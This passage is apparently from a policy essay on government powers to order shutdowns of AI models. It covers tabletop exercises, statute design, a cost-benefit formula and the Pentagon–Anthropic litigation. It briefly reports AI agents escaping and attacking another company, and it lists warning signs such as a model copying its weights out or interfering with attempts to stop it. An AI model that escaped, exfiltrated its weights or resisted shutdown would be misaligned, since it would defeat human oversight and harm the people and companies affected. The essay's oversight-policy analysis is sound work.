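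The exercises do not measure how well a real shutdown would go. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. In the scenario, the agents had spread around the world before anyone identified them, so a shutdown was almost certain to look inadequate. The participants also mostly discussed the machines under attack, which are harder to list and switch off than one company's AI model.

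*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes an easier case for a shutdown. In one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers facing criminals who used a fictional model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. The government had funded the model's developer. In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the ministers lost the influence they had had over the first developer.

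Even before that, the officials struggled to act. They had not agreed on when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They depended on the developer's account of the risks, and acting against a company they had backed meant admitting a mistake. Legal authority alone would not have solved these problems. The officials wanted thresholds agreed in advance, their own experts to test models, and regular information from developers.

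*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a finding by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that governments are underprepared for a major AI incident in the next one to three years. The paper suggests that companies share their detailed accident scenarios with governments, which could use them in drills. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, based on a full-day exercise with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025, urges governments to start assessing the hardest cases immediately.

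China may have an organisational advantage. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that the country classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and that its cybersecurity standards committee has adapted the four-stage disaster response system for AI. Officials therefore have a familiar procedure, but this does not show that they have practised stopping a model.

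OpenAI changed its procedures after the Hugging Face breach. When its monitoring software flags that an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, staff must now pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. According to the company, this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. To use that extra time, a government would need to receive the alarm from OpenAI and have someone on duty with the authority to act on it.

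## When should a government order a shutdown, and who should check it?

A government should order a shutdown when it can expect the shutdown to prevent more harm than it causes, and when no milder measure would work nearly as well. Officials will rarely be able to estimate either harm well, and some may have bad motives, so much of the disagreement is about who may give the order and how soon someone else can cancel it.

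### The case for a statutory power

An AI agent can break into a company's network within hours, so officials have no time to debate which law applies. A statute could settle that in advance. Without one, officials may have a fast power that doesn't fit the danger. The June 2026 export letter worked within hours, but it restricted only foreigners' access. A similar letter would not require Marlow to stop its model from attacking other companies if the model ran on Marlow's own servers and only American staff were using it. Speed also depends on how legislators write the law. The European Commission's full procedure, for example, would take months.

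Marlow's engineers could stop the model faster than any official. But a shutdown would cost Marlow about $5.5 million a day in revenue, while other people would bear most of the damage from a catastrophe. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models?* collects the opinions of six lawyers and businesspeople. One of them, Mike Litvinenko, would let companies keep their own emergency stop but give the formal power to order a shutdown to a public body with technical staff, a clear standard of evidence and court oversight.

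Companies sometimes put safety first, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they held back new models in 2026. But neither had to take those models away from paying customers, which would have been harder.

The best argument for a statute is that officials will act without one. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. After a serious incident, a government under that pressure would probably use whatever law was available, as the Commerce Department did in June. A statute could set the standard of proof and the company's rights beforehand. But officials could still use other laws for the same purpose unless the statute barred them from doing so.

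### The case against, and some replies

Officials might shut down a model that poses little danger. Supporters of a shutdown power can reply that doing nothing may also be a mistake, and that a government can reverse a shutdown but not a mass-casualty attack. That reply is convincing only if the law requires officials to end a mistaken shutdown quickly.

Governments may also use the power to punish a company for its views, or threaten to. Ranjith Raghunath, another of TechRound's contributors, thinks AI companies are best placed to control the technology because the current US government uses regulations "as a cudgel". Rafael Sarim Oezdemir trusts neither companies nor governments and wants an independent international authority. Such a body would still need a national government to enforce its orders. A narrow statute would better address the fear of abuse. Governments can already punish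 companies under broad laws, and a statute that let a judge check whether the conditions for a shutdown were met would be harder to misuse.

A third worry is that attackers could use the shutdown mechanism. If hospitals, banks and air traffic control all depended on one model, anyone who took control of its shutdown mechanism could disrupt them all at once. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an op-ed against the AI Kill Switch Act, opens with a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and locked its human controllers out of its servers. It treats such scenarios as science fiction, which "makes for bad policy", although eight days earlier OpenAI had disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, in which AI agents escaped and attacked another company.

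A government can have the legal power to order a shutdown without having a remote button to carry it out. An official could send the order to Marlow, whose engineers would verify it and use the controls they already need to run the service. An attacker who got into those controls could take the model down with or without a shutdown law. The objection is much stronger against off switches in chips, which someone outside the company could operate. An enemy might also provoke a real order, for instance by publishing an alarming jailbreak of a model that American security teams rely on. Officials would need to test the jailbreak before acting on it.

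A halt also interrupts useful work. The June shutdown made customers hesitant, which Maldonado calls "a real tax on productivity", but she concludes that officials should still have power to act, under clearer rules. She proposes giving companies written notice, a chance to respond and repair the problem, fixed deadlines and an appeal. Officials would start with limited steps, such as extra safeguards on the code-writing that a jailbreak had unlocked. They would order a global shutdown at the outset only if there were a credible risk of catastrophe.

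Maldonado would also require officials to show that open-weight or foreign systems do not already offer the capability that worries them. This requirement makes sense when the danger is misuse, but not when the model itself is out of control, because stopping that model helps regardless of what other models can do. She also wants a common system for rating jailbreaks, so that "severe risk" means the same thing to regulators, developers and researchers.

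### How likely must a catastrophe be?

A simple formula shows how the benefits and costs combine. An order is worth its cost when

p × L × r > C

where p is the chance that the model will cause a catastrophe if nobody stops it, L is the loss, r is the share of the loss that the order averts, and C is the cost of the halt.

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a catastrophe has probability p without a shutdown order and would cost $500 billion. Halting Marlow's model would cost $2 billion and prevent half the loss. The expected saving is then p × $250 billion, which exceeds $2 billion if p is above 0.8 percent. But if other people already hold copies of the weights, the order might prevent only 5 percent of the loss. The expected saving would fall to p × $25 billion, and p would have to be above 8 percent for the saving to exceed the cost.

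At a probability of 0.8 percent, officials would on average stop 125 models to catch one that would have caused a catastrophe. The companies behind the other 124 could truthfully say that nothing would have happened. So finding that a halted model was harmless doesn't prove that the order was a mistake. But the 125 halts would cost $250 billion, as much as they would be expected to save, so such orders would not be a cheap precaution.

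Even when a full shutdown passes the test, a narrower order may be better. If p is 1 percent, the full shutdown saves an expected $2.5 billion and costs $2 billion, for a net gain of $0.5 billion. If disabling only the model's ability to write code would avert 30 percent of the loss and cost $100 million, it would save an expected $1.5 billion, for a net gain of $1.4 billion.

Two competent experts could reach opposite conclusions using the formula, because nobody can reliably tell a 0.8 percent chance of catastrophe from an 8 percent one. The formula also assigns a monetary value to deaths and treats a disaster from which a society never recovers as just a larger loss. It doesn't account for who pays, although Marlow and its customers would bear most of the cost of an order that protects everyone. It also doesn't account for what officials might learn during a halt. A halt of a few days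 gives them time to test the model, and may be worthwhile even if a halt of six months is not.

### The Pentagon's action against Anthropic

The formula also assumes that whoever gives the order is trying to prevent a catastrophe. A federal judge found that officials had another motive when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", in the most thoroughly litigated dispute between the US government and an AI company. The Pentagon did not shut down a model, but the dispute is evidence of how officials might abuse a shutdown power and how well courts would protect a company.

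According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days on 24 February to drop its bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance and accept "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

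An under secretary set out the government's whole rationale in a four-page memo on the next business day, warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or shut it down. The government later stopped relying on the under secretary's warning. Anthropic could have corrected the mistake at once if officials had shown it the memo. According to a court brief by Anthropic (2026), the company did not receive the written determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March.

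On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair process. She pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security just before he declared it a danger. The day after the formal designation, the under secretary who had called Anthropic hostile told the company that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

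The statute Lin was applying already had safeguards, requiring a written finding that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and notice to Congress. Officials produced the finding, but the record didn't show which milder measures they had considered. Legislators who write similar safeguards into a shutdown law should expect some officials to treat them as a formality unless a judge checks. Lin did so fairly quickly, blocking the measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued.

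Anthropic did worse in a parallel case. The Pentagon had also designated it under a second procurement law. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that this law lets a company petition the D.C. Circuit appeals court within 60 days. On 8 April, that court refused to suspend the designation. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to MeriTalk.

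The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority held that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute gave the Pentagon enough reason to think Claude might be unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected the free-speech and due-process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covered.

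The Pentagon has a reasonable case for not depending on Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a military cannot plan properly if a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology, though he accepts that citing national security should not end judicial review. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic is much harder to justify, and the government retreated from it. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers told Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude for non-Pentagon work.

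On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny, says the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling when Congress's words suggest that the law was aimed at different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, the court was not known to have decided whether to rehear the case. Lin's ruling, which concerns the other statute, was still in effect in late September.

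The D.C. Circuit's ruling matters more than Lin's for a future shutdown power, because challenges under either the AI Kill Switch Act or the FRONTIER Act could end up in that court. If the September ruling stands, a company will struggle to persuade those judges to overrule an official who cites national security, even if there is evidence of a political motive.

### Should officials wait for harm?

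If officials may order a shutdown only after deaths or large losses, they have firmer evidence and it is harder for them to invent a danger. But if the first incident is a catastrophe, the order comes too late to prevent much of the loss. Waiting makes even less sense for open-weight models, so Maldonado would have any evaluation requirements for them apply before release.

A law could instead name warning signs that officials can verify before anyone is hurt, such as a model copying its weights to an outside server, interfering with an attempt to stop it, or exceeding a published limit in an independent test. No list will cover every danger, so the law would also need to give officials a general power to act when a catastrophe is imminent. Officials using that power should have to meet a higher standard of proof, since they would be relying more on their own judgement.

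### A minister or a judge?

A minister can act within minutes and answers to elected legislators, but is the person most likely to have a political grudge. A specialist regulator understands the technology better, though it may lack the standing to stop a product that millions of people use. Judges are more independent, but they have no engineers of their own and depend on the evidence each side brings. Ryoji Morii points out in TechRound's article that people can abuse the power if too few hold it, but that sharing it among too many makes it useless when needed.

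In an emergency, American law lets the attorney general authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent immediately, but he or she must apply to a special court for approval within seven days. A shutdown law could work the same way. A minister would sign the order on the written advice of a technical agency, and the order would lapse unless a judge confirmed it within a week. Marlow wouldn't have to sue, and the government would have to prove its case while the evidence was fresh.

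Lin's ruling helps show when officials may act before giving notice. Normally, before labelling an organisation a security risk, they must notify it, disclose the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing. They can skip these steps in a real emergency, such as when a suspected terrorist group might move its money before the government freezes it. A model spreading between servers would surely be such an emergency. In June, officials spent part of a day urging Anthropic to withdraw its models. In a case like that, they would have time to send the company the evidence and read a short reply.

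Court review after a shutdown can be slow and weak. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's petition, even on an expedited schedule. In August, it found that the Pentagon had used an unfair procedure to label Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, a "Chinese military company", but sent the decision back without cancelling the label. An AI company could win its case and still have its model kept offline. Under a shutdown law, an order should therefore end when a court finds a serious procedural error, unless the judge thinks the model is too dangerous to restart.

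### When should an order expire?

An expiry date makes officials justify keeping the model offline, instead of letting the order continue by default. Two weeks would be a reasonable limit for a first order that a judge has confirmed. Anthropic trained its new classifier in about that time in June, and even Lin's preliminary ruling took slightly longer.

If the danger lasts longer than two weeks, officials could ask the judge to renew the order, but they should need new evidence or a specific explanation of what remains unsafe. Otherwise they could repeat a short order indefinitely. The law should also let a court rule on an order that has expired or been lifted. Without such a rule, officials can lift an order before any ruling, as the Commerce Department did in June, and use the same power again without knowing whether it is lawful.

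### Should the government publish its reasons?

The government should give the company and the judge its full reasons with the order, so that officials would find it harder to invent a better explanation later. In the Pentagon case, the under secretary told the court on 17 March that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he dropped that argument and relied instead on the risk of faulty updates.

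The public also needs to know the reasons for a shutdown, but a detailed account of a jailbreak could help criminals use it. The government could publish a short summary immediately and the technical details after the company has fixed the flaw, as security researchers commonly do. A judge should decide whether anything needs to stay secret for longer. The Pentagon argued that the law it relied on let it limit what it disclosed to Anthropic, but then filed the entire record on the court's public website.

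### Who should pay for a mistaken halt?

If officials order shutdowns when the probability of harm is small, most of the companies they stop would not have caused any. Fairness might then require the public to cover part of those companies' losses, since the shutdowns are meant to protect the public. American courts mostly rejected compensation claims from businesses that governments closed during the Covid-19 pandemic, so an AI company probably could not count on payment unless the shutdown law provided for it.

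Compensation could also encourage companies to report problems. When bird flu reaches a farm, the US Department of Agriculture pays for birds that it orders destroyed but not for those that have already died of the disease, so farmers gain by reporting early. A shutdown law could similarly cover part of Marlow's losses if Marlow had met its safety duties and reported the danger promptly, but it should provide nothing to a company that hid a fault.

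But officials who had to find $2 billion might hesitate to stop a dangerous model, and taxpayers would be insuring a wealthy company against the risks of its own product. A capped fund that developers pay into in advance would reduce both problems. It could pay small customers first, because they had no part in creating the danger and may not survive a month without the model.
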